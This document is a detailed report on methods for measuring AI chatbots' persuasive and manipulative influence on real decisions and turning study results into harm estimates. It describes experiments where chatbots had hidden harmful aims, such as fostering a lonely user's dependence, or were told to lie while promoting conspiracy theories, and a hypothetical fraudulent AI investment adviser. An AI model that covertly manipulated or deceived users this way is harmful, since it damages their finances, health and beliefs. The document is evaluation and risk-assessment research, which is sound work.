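Only seven people received advice in the "very high" stakes category, too few for a reliable average, so the chart leaves them out. The scoring instructions gave marriage, divorce and large investments as examples of life-altering decisions, so the study provides little evidence about the choices that worry regulators most. The stakes were also not randomly assigned. People with more serious problems may have been more motivated to do something about them, which could hide a tendency to be more careful when the stakes are high.

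The results also rely on self-report. People forget, and some like to say that they acted on good advice. The 59.5% in the control group may include many people who would say yes to almost any such question. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups doesn't measure the chatbot's influence, because the two groups received advice about different things. Someone who saw her doctor after the conversation may have meant to go anyway, and there was no comparison group with the same problems but no chatbot. However, people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot did more than approve existing plans.

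The influence could also grow with use. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and their reported willingness to take its advice rose slightly with each session, whether or not the chatbot knew anything about them. A study of a single 20-minute conversation may therefore underestimate the effect of an assistant that people consult every day.

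Because the filter removed bad advice, we can't tell from the results how many people would follow it. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. That is somewhat reassuring about clumsy manipulation, but a skilled manipulator would give better reasons.

A better test would randomly vary which of two sound recommendations the chatbot made. It might advise some people with back pain to book an appointment with a physiotherapist, and others to start with gentle exercises. Researchers could then compare how many people in each group booked an appointment, asking for proof of each booking. This would measure the chatbot's influence on a real decision that mattered, without exposing anyone to bad advice.

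### Which parts of the stakes each design keeps

| Design | Size of the loss | Whether it can be undone | Loss to others | Moral wrong | Whether the decision seems real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock scam | Benefits seem at risk, but nobody asks for money | Dropped, though worry can last until debriefing | Dropped | Dropped | Kept, unless people suspect a test |
| Phishing test | An account may seem at risk | Dropped | An employer's data may seem at risk | Dropped | Kept at first, weaker after repeated tests |
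| Harmless request after a week of conversation | Dropped; a few minutes of effort | Dropped for the app; attachment may remain | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Stopping at 150 volts | Dropped for the participant | Mostly dropped; the worst apparent injuries come later | Partly kept; the learner seems to be in pain | Partly kept | Kept for those who believe in the shocks |
| Limited or refunded loss | Kept up to the researchers' budget | Kept if the loss stands, dropped after a refund | Possible if someone else would get the money | Usually dropped | Kept if people believe in the loss |
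| Following real advice | Kept, but rarely extreme | Kept | Possible, for instance for a partner | Mostly dropped by the filter | Kept |

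## Test substitute decisions

Researchers can run a mock scam, but they can't let a chatbot try to talk a cancer patient out of treatment. They can instead study a different decision and argue that people would make the harmful one in much the same way. That argument always depends on an assumption, which researchers can often test without hurting anyone.

### Persuading people towards something good

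Getting vaccinated is a real decision that affects a person's health and can't be undone. An ethics board can still approve a study in which a chatbot encourages it, because the researchers expect people to benefit. Conspiracy theories offer a similar opportunity to study persuasion. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbot persuasion on theories about events that are still developing.

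Anyone who uses such a study to estimate harm has to assume that people are as easy to lead into a mistake as out of one. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. True claims usually have better evidence, which should help the protective chatbot, but a chatbot that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

In experiments that test the assumption directly, Costello and colleagues had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants' average belief in the first experiment began at 55 out of 100, so they had about as much room to move up as down. The table shows the average change in belief in the three experiments that used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

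| Version of the chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard model, free to lie | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Told to use only accurate information | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

In the first two experiments, the difference between the directions could be due to chance. In the third, the honest chatbot was much better at lowering belief than at raising it, partly because it often ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. A protective trial will nearly always use an honest chatbot. On these figures, its result would be close to the effect of a lying chatbot in the harmful direction (11.0 points against 11.9), but more than twice the effect of an honest chatbot in that direction.

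The averages also don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount, which matters for drastic decisions. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. If a harmful act requires a complete change of mind, a protective trial may overstate how many people would change their minds that much.

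Protective trials may be better at identifying who is susceptible. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether the chatbot argued for or against a theory, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. However, women were more responsive than men mainly when the chatbot argued against a theory, so not every pattern holds in both cases.

In a fourth experiment, 1,272 participants also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot was supposed to argue against the theory, the proportion of participants who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share a post opposing it rose by 22. When the chatbot was supposed to argue for the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by only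 4 to 9 points with three of the four models, and none of those increases was statistically significant. With the fourth model, GPT-5.2, it fell by 21 points, because that model mostly refused to promote the theories.

Costello and colleagues calculate that arguing against a theory shifted the posts 28 times as much as arguing for it. Most of that ratio comes from the refusals, so it reflects the models' behavior more than people's responses. The ratio was about three in conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions. The small effects are also uncertain. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the increase was 8.8 points, but the true figure could be from about zero to 18.

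The researchers think people are more careful about what they tell others because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. The gap remained among participants whose own belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side, which supports that explanation. Nobody published anything, so the act was still imagined, but this is one of the few AI experiments in which the outcome could have harmed someone other than the participant. It suggests that a protective trial would overstate how well a chatbot can get people to mislead others. The same caution would not protect a fraud victim who thinks the fund is genuine.

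### When the harmful direction looks stronger

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found the opposite imbalance. They tested their framework, PUPPET, on 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked an everyday question on a topic such as money, health or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots had a hidden harmful aim, such as making a lonely user depend on them. Others had a hidden prosocial aim, such as encouraging the user to see friends, and the rest had no hidden aim. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement before and after the conversation.

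Participants' agreement moved about 10 points towards the harmful aims. It moved slightly away from the prosocial ones, by 0.4 points when the chatbot had personal information about the participant and 2.8 points when it did not. Neither shift was distinguishable from zero. If the researchers had tested only the prosocial chatbots, they would have concluded that GPT-4o had no influence on these beliefs.

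Shen and colleagues suggest that the harmful chatbots simply had more room to change people's ratings. Someone who rates a harmful idea at 20 out of 100 can raise that rating by 80 points but lower it by only 20, so a person who already holds the healthy view can't move much closer to it. The researchers could check this by comparing the chatbots' effects on people who started near the middle of the scale.

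"Harmful" also describes the chatbot's aim here, not necessarily the belief. One of the statements was "AI can provide emotional support", which a sensible person might well accept. Shen and colleagues deliberately left out extreme harms, and they measured only beliefs, immediately after the conversation.

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people and found that a chatbot allowed to lie changed beliefs by similar amounts in both directions. Participants in PUPPET probably leaned towards the healthy view already, so the protective chatbots had little room to change their beliefs. It is therefore reasonable to assume that harmful and protective chatbots have similar effects on the beliefs of undecided people, but not on those of people in general.

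This is a serious limit, because most very harmful acts have low baseline rates. If 99% of savers would keep their pension where it is, a chatbot that encouraged them to do so could raise the share by one percentage point at most. A trial would look reassuring even if the chatbot were very persuasive. Researchers should choose a protective decision that splits people roughly evenly, and interpret the result as applying to people who are undecided.

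### Professionals in a realistic exercise

Another substitute is to have professionals do their ordinary work but ensure that nobody acts on the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to work out whether an advice service had raised productivity on the farms of an invented cooperative. The analysts then recommended either extending the service to every farm or ending it.

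The analysts had to make four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

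*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts sided with the agent on 86% of the technical choices, where 50% would mean no influence. This means the agent's lean changed the probability of picking a given answer by 72 percentage points. On the final recommendation, the lean made a difference of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With so few analysts, the true difference could be anywhere from about −1 to 35 points.

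Even 35 is far below 72, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the recommendation, like the details, had no consequences, since the cooperative did not exist and no farmer could lose the service. The gap therefore does not show that people defer on details but think for themselves when a decision has consequences.

The task's design is a better explanation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) mentions that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% before extending the service. An analyst who estimated a gain of 8% would have found it hard to recommend ending the service, whatever the agent preferred. No such rule limited the technical choices.

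Those choices also affected the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations from the agent's random leans on the technical choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly by influencing the analysis, and the 17 points don't include that effect. Citing the 17 points as evidence that experts resist AI on important decisions would therefore be nearly backwards.

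Researchers could test whether consequences matter by dropping the board's threshold and truthfully telling half the analysts that a real organisation will act on their recommendations.

The trial also gives little evidence about how analysts respond to bad advice. Both answers were defensible, and relying on the agent was reasonable, since IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without it and 6% of those done with it. Since nobody will use the results of an exercise, researchers could safely add a choice on which the agent argues for a plainly wrong answer. If analysts accepted that answer much less often than the defensible ones, the 72 points would overstate the danger from a manipulative agent.

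When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This matters for the design of any such exercise, because asking the analysts what influenced them would have missed most of the effect. The coin flip revealed the effect because it made the leans independent of the analysts' own views.

### Pension choices and hospital visits

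In the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to people's final portfolios. This average reflects two kinds of resistance. Nearly a fifth of participants changed nothing after seeing the advice. Among those who did make changes, 95% moved towards the recommended portfolio, but on average only about halfway. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

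A person dividing money among funds can go only halfway towards a bad portfolio and so take on only part of the extra risk. An all-or-nothing request doesn't allow partial compliance, so the 37% is a poor guide to how many people would comply with one.

Applying the result to harmful advice also requires assuming that people follow bad recommendations as readily as sound ones. Greubel and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since their chatbot was at least as influential when it promoted the worse of two funds. Both experiments used imaginary investments, so the comparison tests the effect of worse advice but not of larger losses.

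In *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment with real stakes, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The study covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Nobody told the chatbot to steer patients, but it was far more cautious about drugs than about tests. It added warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of those of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

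| Outcome of the visit | Without the offer | Effect of the offer | Estimated effect on those who used the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient received a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Patient had a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |

The figures in the last column are much larger because only 17% of patients who received the offer took it up. The calculation assumes that the offer had no effect on the rest. These figures apply to patients who chose to consult a chatbot, who were more often young, male and employed than other patients.

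These findings count against the explanation that health results in the Google DeepMind study were weak because people are careful about their health. Sick people went into a consultation influenced by a chatbot's leanings, and the treatment they received changed.

The advice is hard to classify as protective or harmful. It helps patients who avoid a needless antibiotic but can hurt those who go without a necessary drug, and Chen and colleagues can't say how many of each there were. They found no sign of worse health in the short term. Because the advice could harm some patients, the experiment comes closer to measuring harmful influence than most protective trials do.

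Patients made these decisions with their doctors, though. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and were largely absent among doctors who emphasised their own authority. A knowledgeable second person can evidently block a chatbot's influence, and would presumably try harder if the request were dangerous. Someone moving her savings on her phone may have no such person to check the decision.

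The comparison was also between a chatbot and no chatbot, so some of the effect may come from patients being better informed rather than from which way the advice leaned. Chen and colleagues could separate these two causes by comparing two medically sound chatbots, one that favours early testing and one that favours waiting.

### A virtual victim

When the concern is harm to someone else, researchers can replace the victim. In a 2006 virtual version of Milgram's experiment, Slater and colleagues asked 34 people to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. The participants all knew she was not real. Twenty-three could see and hear her as she protested, and the other 11 communicated with her through text.

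All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 and six stopped earlier, three of them just before the final shock. Skin conductance and heart activity showed more stress in the people who saw her suffer.

The assumption is that people treat a virtual victim as they would a real one. Milgram's results allow a partial check. His participants obeyed less when the learner was closer to them, and the virtual version reproduced that pattern, although the sample was so small that the difference in how many people stopped could be due to chance.

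Signs of bodily stress, such as a racing heart, do not prove that someone's decisions follow the same rules as in real life, since people sweat during horror films without leaving the cinema. The figure of 17 out of 23 is also not an estimate of how many people would hurt a stranger, because a participant who knew that the woman felt nothing had a good reason to finish. Like Burger's shortened procedure, the method is more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating that proportion.

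### Tests without people

Some tests involve no people. The best known for harmful persuasion is the Attempt to Persuade Eval, or APE, from *It's the Thought that Counts*. According to UK Government BEIS's *APE*, it uses three AI models. One is told to persuade, a second plays the user, and a third judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The topics range from whether cake is better than pie to terrorism.

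The test measures whether models are willing to attempt persuasion on harmful topics. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that many leading models readily tried when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues) later found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

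Willingness matters because a chatbot that refuses can't do the harm. But tests with simulated users can't show whether a willing chatbot is persuasive. The fourth conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues allows a comparison between willingness and persuasiveness, because they applied APE's method of judging attempts to conversations with real people. The table covers the conversations in which they told the model to promote the conspiracy theory.

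| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in participants' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +21 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14 points |

The attempt rate clearly separates GPT-5.2 from the others. It is much less useful for comparing the three willing models, whose rates are close together and whose effects overlap once we account for chance. Counting falsehoods would have been misleading, because the model with the largest effect told far fewer of them than Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro.

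The table also shows that a model's willingness to persuade depends on the topic. Claude models almost always refused to argue for extremism, but Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always argued for a conspiracy theory. So a low attempt rate for terrorism is not evidence that a model would refuse to promote a bad investment.

Using simulated users in place of people assumes that an AI model's change of mind matches a human's. In a related test, Shen and colleagues gave four models the full record of each PUPPET conversation and the participant's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final one. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how people's ratings changed. Adding the participant's age, personality and other details did not reliably improve the predictions.

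The average errors ranged from 1.3 points too low to 2.8 points too high. These errors are substantial because the hidden aims moved beliefs by only 5.8 points on average. Automated ratings of how manipulative a conversation was did even worse, and most barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved.

Those models had read what a real person typed. A simulated user must also generate the person's side of the conversation, and it has no savings to lose or family to ask for advice. Developers can reasonably use simulated users to find out which instructions a model will follow, or to choose a few versions of a chatbot for a trial with people. They can't use them to measure a chatbot's influence on people, because no person's choice has changed.

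### How to choose a substitute

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a chatbot could persuade people to stop taking a medicine they need. It can't test this directly, so it considers a trial in which a chatbot encourages people to keep taking the medicine. The following steps would show whether the trial is a good enough substitute before the agency pays for it.

1. **Write down the assumption as a claim that could be false.** Here it is that a chatbot can talk people out of a treatment as easily as it can talk them into one.
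2. **Find a case where both directions are harmless.** Many healthy adults could take a vitamin supplement or leave it. The agency could recruit people who are undecided, and randomly assign them to a chatbot that recommends the supplement, a chatbot that advises against bothering, or a conversation about something else. It would then offer everyone a free packet and record who took it.
3. **Decide in advance what result would rule the substitute out.** The agency might reject it if one direction turned out to be only half as strong as the other. If about half the control group took the packet, reliably distinguishing an effect of 10 percentage points from one of 5 would require about 12,500 people. A small trial that finds no difference between the directions has not confirmed the assumption.
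4. **Run the check before the main study.** If the effects are similar, the agency can go ahead. If discouragement works twice as well, it should either allow for that when it interprets the main study or choose another substitute.
5. **Repeat the check as close to the harmful case as ethics allows.** People may be easily talked out of a vitamin and stubborn about their heart pills. The agency could go on to a treatment that matters more but has two equally good options, and see whether the balance between the directions changes.

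## Turn the evidence into a risk estimate

An experiment measures how far a chatbot moved the people who took part. A regulator or developer needs a different number, which is how many people would come to harm because of the chatbot. One formula connects the two:

**added harm = people exposed × (rate of the harmful choice with influence − baseline rate)**

Suppose a chatbot recommends a fraudulent fund to a million people. If 0.3% of them invest within a year, and 0.1% would have put money into such a fund anyway, the chatbot has added 2,000 of the 3,000 victims. Both rates must cover the same people, the same period and the same kind of harm. The baseline should include people who would have fallen for some other fraudulent fund, because the chatbot only changed which fraud they fell for.

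The rate with influence has to come from a study of harmless choices.

### Why percentage points do not carry over

Imagine a study in which a chatbot raises the share of people choosing an option from 40% to 57.1%, a rise of 17.1 percentage points. The same rise is hard to believe for a choice that only 1% of people make anyway, because it would bring the share to 18.1%, or 171,000 extra people per million. When 40% already choose an option, many of the others are probably close to choosing it, so a modest push moves a lot of them. Most people are nowhere near making a choice that only 1% make.

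An estimate therefore needs a measure of the persuasive effect that could plausibly stay the same when the baseline changes. Two models provide such a measure, and both fit the study perfectly.

The odds-ratio model assumes that influence always multiplies the odds by the same number:

1. In the study, the odds rise from 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 to 0.571 ÷ 0.429 = 1.33, so the odds ratio is 2.
2. At a baseline of 1%, the odds are 0.01 ÷ 0.99 = 0.0101.
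3. Doubling them gives 0.0202.
4. Converting back to a share gives 0.0202 ÷ 1.0202, or 1.98%.

The threshold model assumes that everyone has some resistance to the choice and makes it if their resistance falls below a fixed point. Resistance follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and influence lowers everyone's resistance by the same amount:

1. On a bell curve, 40% of people lie below a point 0.25 standard deviations under the average, and 57.1% lie below a point 0.18 above it. The chatbot's push is the distance between those points, 0.43 standard deviations.
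2. At a baseline of 1%, the point is 2.33 standard deviations under the average.
3. A push of 0.43 moves it to 1.89 under the average, and 2.9% of people lie below that.

If p₀ is the baseline rate and p₁ is the rate with influence, the odds-ratio model is p₁ = 2p₀ ÷ (1 + p₀). The threshold model is p₁ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + 0.43), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point and Φ⁻¹ gives the point for a given share.

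| Baseline rate | Odds-ratio model | Added cases per million | Threshold model | Added cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the study) | 57.1% | 171,000 | 57.1% | 171,000 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 9,800 | 2.9% | 19,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.39% | 2,900 |

The same data give either 9,800 or 19,000 added cases per million at the 1% baseline, and the proportional gap widens as the choice gets rarer. Both models are threshold models, but the odds-ratio model assumes that resistance follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fatter tails than a normal distribution. They differ only in how many people they place just short of making a rare choice, and a study in which 40% of the control group chose the option provides almost no information about that number.

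To distinguish between the two results, researchers could test the chatbot on a harmless choice that about 1% of people make, such as picking an unpopular gift from a long list. Recruiting more people for the same study wouldn't do this. By a standard calculation, telling 1.98% from 2.9% would take about 15,000 participants, half of them in a control group. Until someone runs such a test, an estimate should give both results.

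### Choosing a transfer factor

Both models assume that the chatbot's push is as strong outside the study as in it. Multiplying the push by a transfer factor removes that assumption. In the threshold model, a factor of 0.5 cuts the push from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.22. In the odds-ratio model, it halves the logarithm of the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 2 falls to about 1.41.

The trials of government nudges show why the scale matters. In percentage points, the factor is 0.16, but fewer people acted without a nudge in the government trials than in the academic ones. On the logarithmic scale, the factor is about 0.23, or about 0.5 after allowing for selective publication. A factor near 0.2 therefore suits an effect from a small study that might have gone unpublished if it had failed, while 0.5 is a better starting point for a large preregistered study.

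The size of the possible loss is not a good reason to set the factor much lower, because the students in Nairobi did no better on most of the hard problems when a month's income was at stake. A low factor is easier to defend if the study's effect depended on politeness or an impressive source, since both probably have less influence when people stand to lose a lot by complying. The two experiments with nurses had very different results, which is a reason to make the range wide in both directions.

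A factor above 1 is plausible when the real influence is stronger than the influence tested in the study. A fraudster's chatbot could talk to someone for weeks instead of 20 minutes, and could lie where the researchers' chatbot had to be honest. The factor can also exceed 1 if the control group saw some persuasive material too, like the one-sided cards in Google DeepMind's study.

For a fraudulent investment, a range of 0.2 to 2 with a middle value of 0.5 seems reasonable. This is a judgement, and someone who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably choose other numbers.

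### An adviser that promotes a fraudulent fund

Suppose fraudsters run an AI investment adviser that recommends their own fund. In the table below, the figures for the first three inputs are invented, and the transfer factors are the judgement-based values given above. The last two columns show the added victims per year when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

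| Input | Low | Middle | High | Added victims, odds-ratio model | Added victims, threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive the recommendation | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 100 to 1,700 | 260 to 4,100 |
| Baseline rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 40 to 4,100 | 130 to 7,400 |
| Odds ratio in the study | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 270 to 580 | 620 to 1,500 |
| Transfer factor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 150 to 3,000 | 330 to 12,000 |

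With every input at its middle value, the adviser adds about 410 victims in the odds-ratio model and 1,030 in the threshold model. If each victim lost £47,000, the average loss in British pension scams in 2025, the added losses would total about £19 million and £48 million, respectively.

The baseline rate affects the risk estimate most, followed by the transfer factor. The study's margin of error affects it least, changing it by a little more than a factor of two, but is the only uncertainty that more participants would reduce. A regulator with money for one more study would probably learn more from a good survey of how many savers already fall for such funds than from doubling the size of the experiment. This ranking of the uncertainties depends on the invented ranges, however, and a country with excellent fraud statistics would have a much narrower range for the baseline.

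The number of people exposed depends partly on how often the AI model behind the adviser refuses to promote the fund. Kowal and colleagues tested models on extreme topics, not investments, so the refusal rate for a fraudulent fund needs to be measured separately.

An average can also hide a small group at high risk. Suppose 20,000 of the million people are unusually trusting, with a baseline of 3% and a transfer factor of 2, while the overall baseline stays at 0.1%. In the odds-ratio model, that group adds about 1,600 victims, and the total number of added victims rises from 410 to nearly 1,800. Calculating such a group's risk separately is better than raising the transfer factor for everyone.

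All the inputs are uncertain, so the overall range is wider than the range in any row of the table. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the right value and the errors are unrelated, a rough calculation gives between a few dozen and about 20,000 added victims. Even a range this wide is enough for some decisions. Forty victims would lose almost £2 million, so a £100,000 safeguard that prevented most of the losses would be worth its cost anywhere in the range. A £50 million safeguard would have to prevent more than 1,000 cases to be worth its cost, and the range is too wide to determine whether it would.

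### What formal theory requires

In work published in the early 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out when a causal result from one population applies to another. Researchers draw a diagram of what causes what, then mark every place where the two populations might differ. If the differences matter only through characteristics that the researchers have measured, they can correct for them:

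**P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the groups z**

Here "do(x)" means that someone imposes the treatment x, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks the population of concern. Researchers weight the result for each group in the study by that group's share of the population of concern. Suppose a chatbot raises investment by 20 percentage points among novices and 5 among experienced investors. In a study with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 12.5 points. If 80% of the savers at risk are novices, the estimated effect for them all is 17 points.

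Reweighting the sample works well for age or experience, but it can't correct for stakes. Nobody in the study could lose a pension, so there is nobody in that position to weight more heavily. If the stakes change how people decide, the formula does not apply, and researchers need either an experiment that varies the stakes or an assumption about what larger stakes would do, which the transfer factor expresses as a number.

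The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman (2023) divide external validity into four parts, each of which needs its own assumption. For the fraudulent fund, these would be:

- **People:** after correcting for measured characteristics, savers respond to the chatbot as participants did.
- **Treatments:** a short scripted conversation works like the fraudster's longer one.
- **Outcomes:** investing a $1 bonus responds to influence in the same way as moving a pension.
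- **Contexts:** the setting changes the effect only through features that the researchers have measured.

Egami and Hartman also separate claims about the size of an effect from claims about its direction. Claims about direction need weaker assumptions, and researchers can test them by deliberately varying the people, treatments, outcomes and settings and checking whether the direction stays the same. The AI experiments give fair support to the claim that a manipulative adviser would increase investment in a bad fund. The formula also requires the size of the effect, and the assumption about outcomes is the hardest to defend because a dollar and a pension are such different stakes.

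It is easy to confuse how often people make a choice with how much a chatbot changes that choice. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with Britain and the United States on 12 outcomes and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. They conclude that results from one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons pooled the chatbot groups with the control group, so they measure only how often people made each choice. The differences are a good reason to measure the baseline rate in every country, but weak evidence that the chatbot's effect varies between countries.

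### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". King explains that the level applies to people who talk with the model directly. It therefore excludes propaganda that someone writes with AI and posts elsewhere.

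"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so the definition has the same structure as the formula. However, the framework does not quantify "severe", and it calls the level exploratory.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early test against this level, with 610 British participants. The design was much like that of Akbulut and colleagues' policy task. The chatbot did better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level and that the results "did not near alert thresholds", the points at which the company starts preparing for a model to reach the level.

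That conclusion may well be right, because severe harm is a high bar. But the report doesn't give the value of the alert threshold, the number of people exposed, a baseline rate for any harmful act or a transfer factor, so outsiders can't check how the company inferred the risk of severe harm from donations. The comparison with the older model is also weak, because even with 421 people talking to each model, the test couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 percentage points on a choice that half of people make.

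If a model did reach the level, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before a general release. The company may consider whether other public models are equally capable, since its own release would then add little risk. The capability level is measured against a world without generative AI, but the company can judge the release against a world where rival chatbots are already available. A model could therefore reach the level and still look acceptable to release.

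In July 2026, the latest version of the framework on Google DeepMind's website was 3.1, from April. The company still assesses new models for harmful manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on the subject.

### OpenAI and the EU

OpenAI's first framework for severe risks, from 2023, covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act on their own. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

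The 2025 version defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the fraud example, even 20,000 victims would lose less than £1 billion in total. A company can reasonably keep a framework for catastrophes narrow, but leaving persuasion out of it doesn't show that persuasion is safe. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks signatories must assess for their most powerful models.

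Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. The ban applies if the system materially distorts people's behaviour, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission's guidelines set no numerical threshold for significant harm. Under them, authorities consider factors such as its severity and whether it can be reversed.

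The phrase "would not otherwise have made" sets a legal baseline for particular people, while an experiment measures groups. In the middle case of the fraud example, the odds-ratio model predicts about 1,410 victims, 410 more than without the adviser. If the adviser talked nobody out of investing, the chance that it made the difference for any one victim is 29% under this model and 51% under the threshold model. A court that asked whether the adviser had more likely than not caused a particular loss could therefore get opposite answers from the same experiment, depending on the model. A group estimate is more useful for judging whether a system is "reasonably likely" to cause harm.

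Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured outcomes that fall short of significant harm. They argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Their results can help a regulator decide which systems to investigate, but donation results alone can't establish either a breach of Article 5 or compliance with it.

### Common errors

The most dangerous mistake is to treat a null result on a trivial choice as evidence of safety. Suppose a chatbot has no statistically significant effect in a study of small donations, with an odds ratio of 1.1 and a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.5. If 0.1% of people would make some harmful choice without the chatbot, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean about 500 more cases per million, even with a transfer factor of 1, so the study is compatible with serious harm as well as with none.

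| Error | How it shows | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a null result as safety | "No significant effect", with no interval | Put the top of the interval through the formula |
| Adding percentage points to a rare choice | A forecast that a tenth of users will do something almost nobody does | Convert the effect to an odds ratio or a shift first |
| Reading an odds ratio as "times as likely" | "Twice as likely" for a rise from 40% to 57.1% | Divide the shares, which gives 1.43 |
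| Counting every victim as added | A total from chat logs or police reports, with no comparison group | Subtract the baseline |
| Discounting twice | A low reply rate reduces both the number exposed and the transfer factor | Use each reason in one input only |
| Using the previous model as the safe standard | "No worse than the last version" | Compare with people who used no AI |
| Giving a single figure | One number of victims, with no inputs shown | Publish the inputs, both models and the range |
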